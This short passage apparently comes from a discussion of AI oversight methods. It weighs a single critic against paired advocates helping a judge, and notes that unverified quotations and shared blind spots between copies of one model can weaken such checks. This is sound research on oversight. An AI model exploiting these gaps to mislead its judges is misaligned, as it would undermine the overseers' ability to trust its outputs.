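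When the judge can see the problem, a single critique seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, provided that tests on questions with known answers show that the critic is the better checker and that the judge examines its objections. When the judge can't see the source, the critic's quotations must also be verified, or the judge must take a second party's word for what the document contains. If both advocates are copies of one model, they may share a blind spot, so some independent evidence is still worth having.
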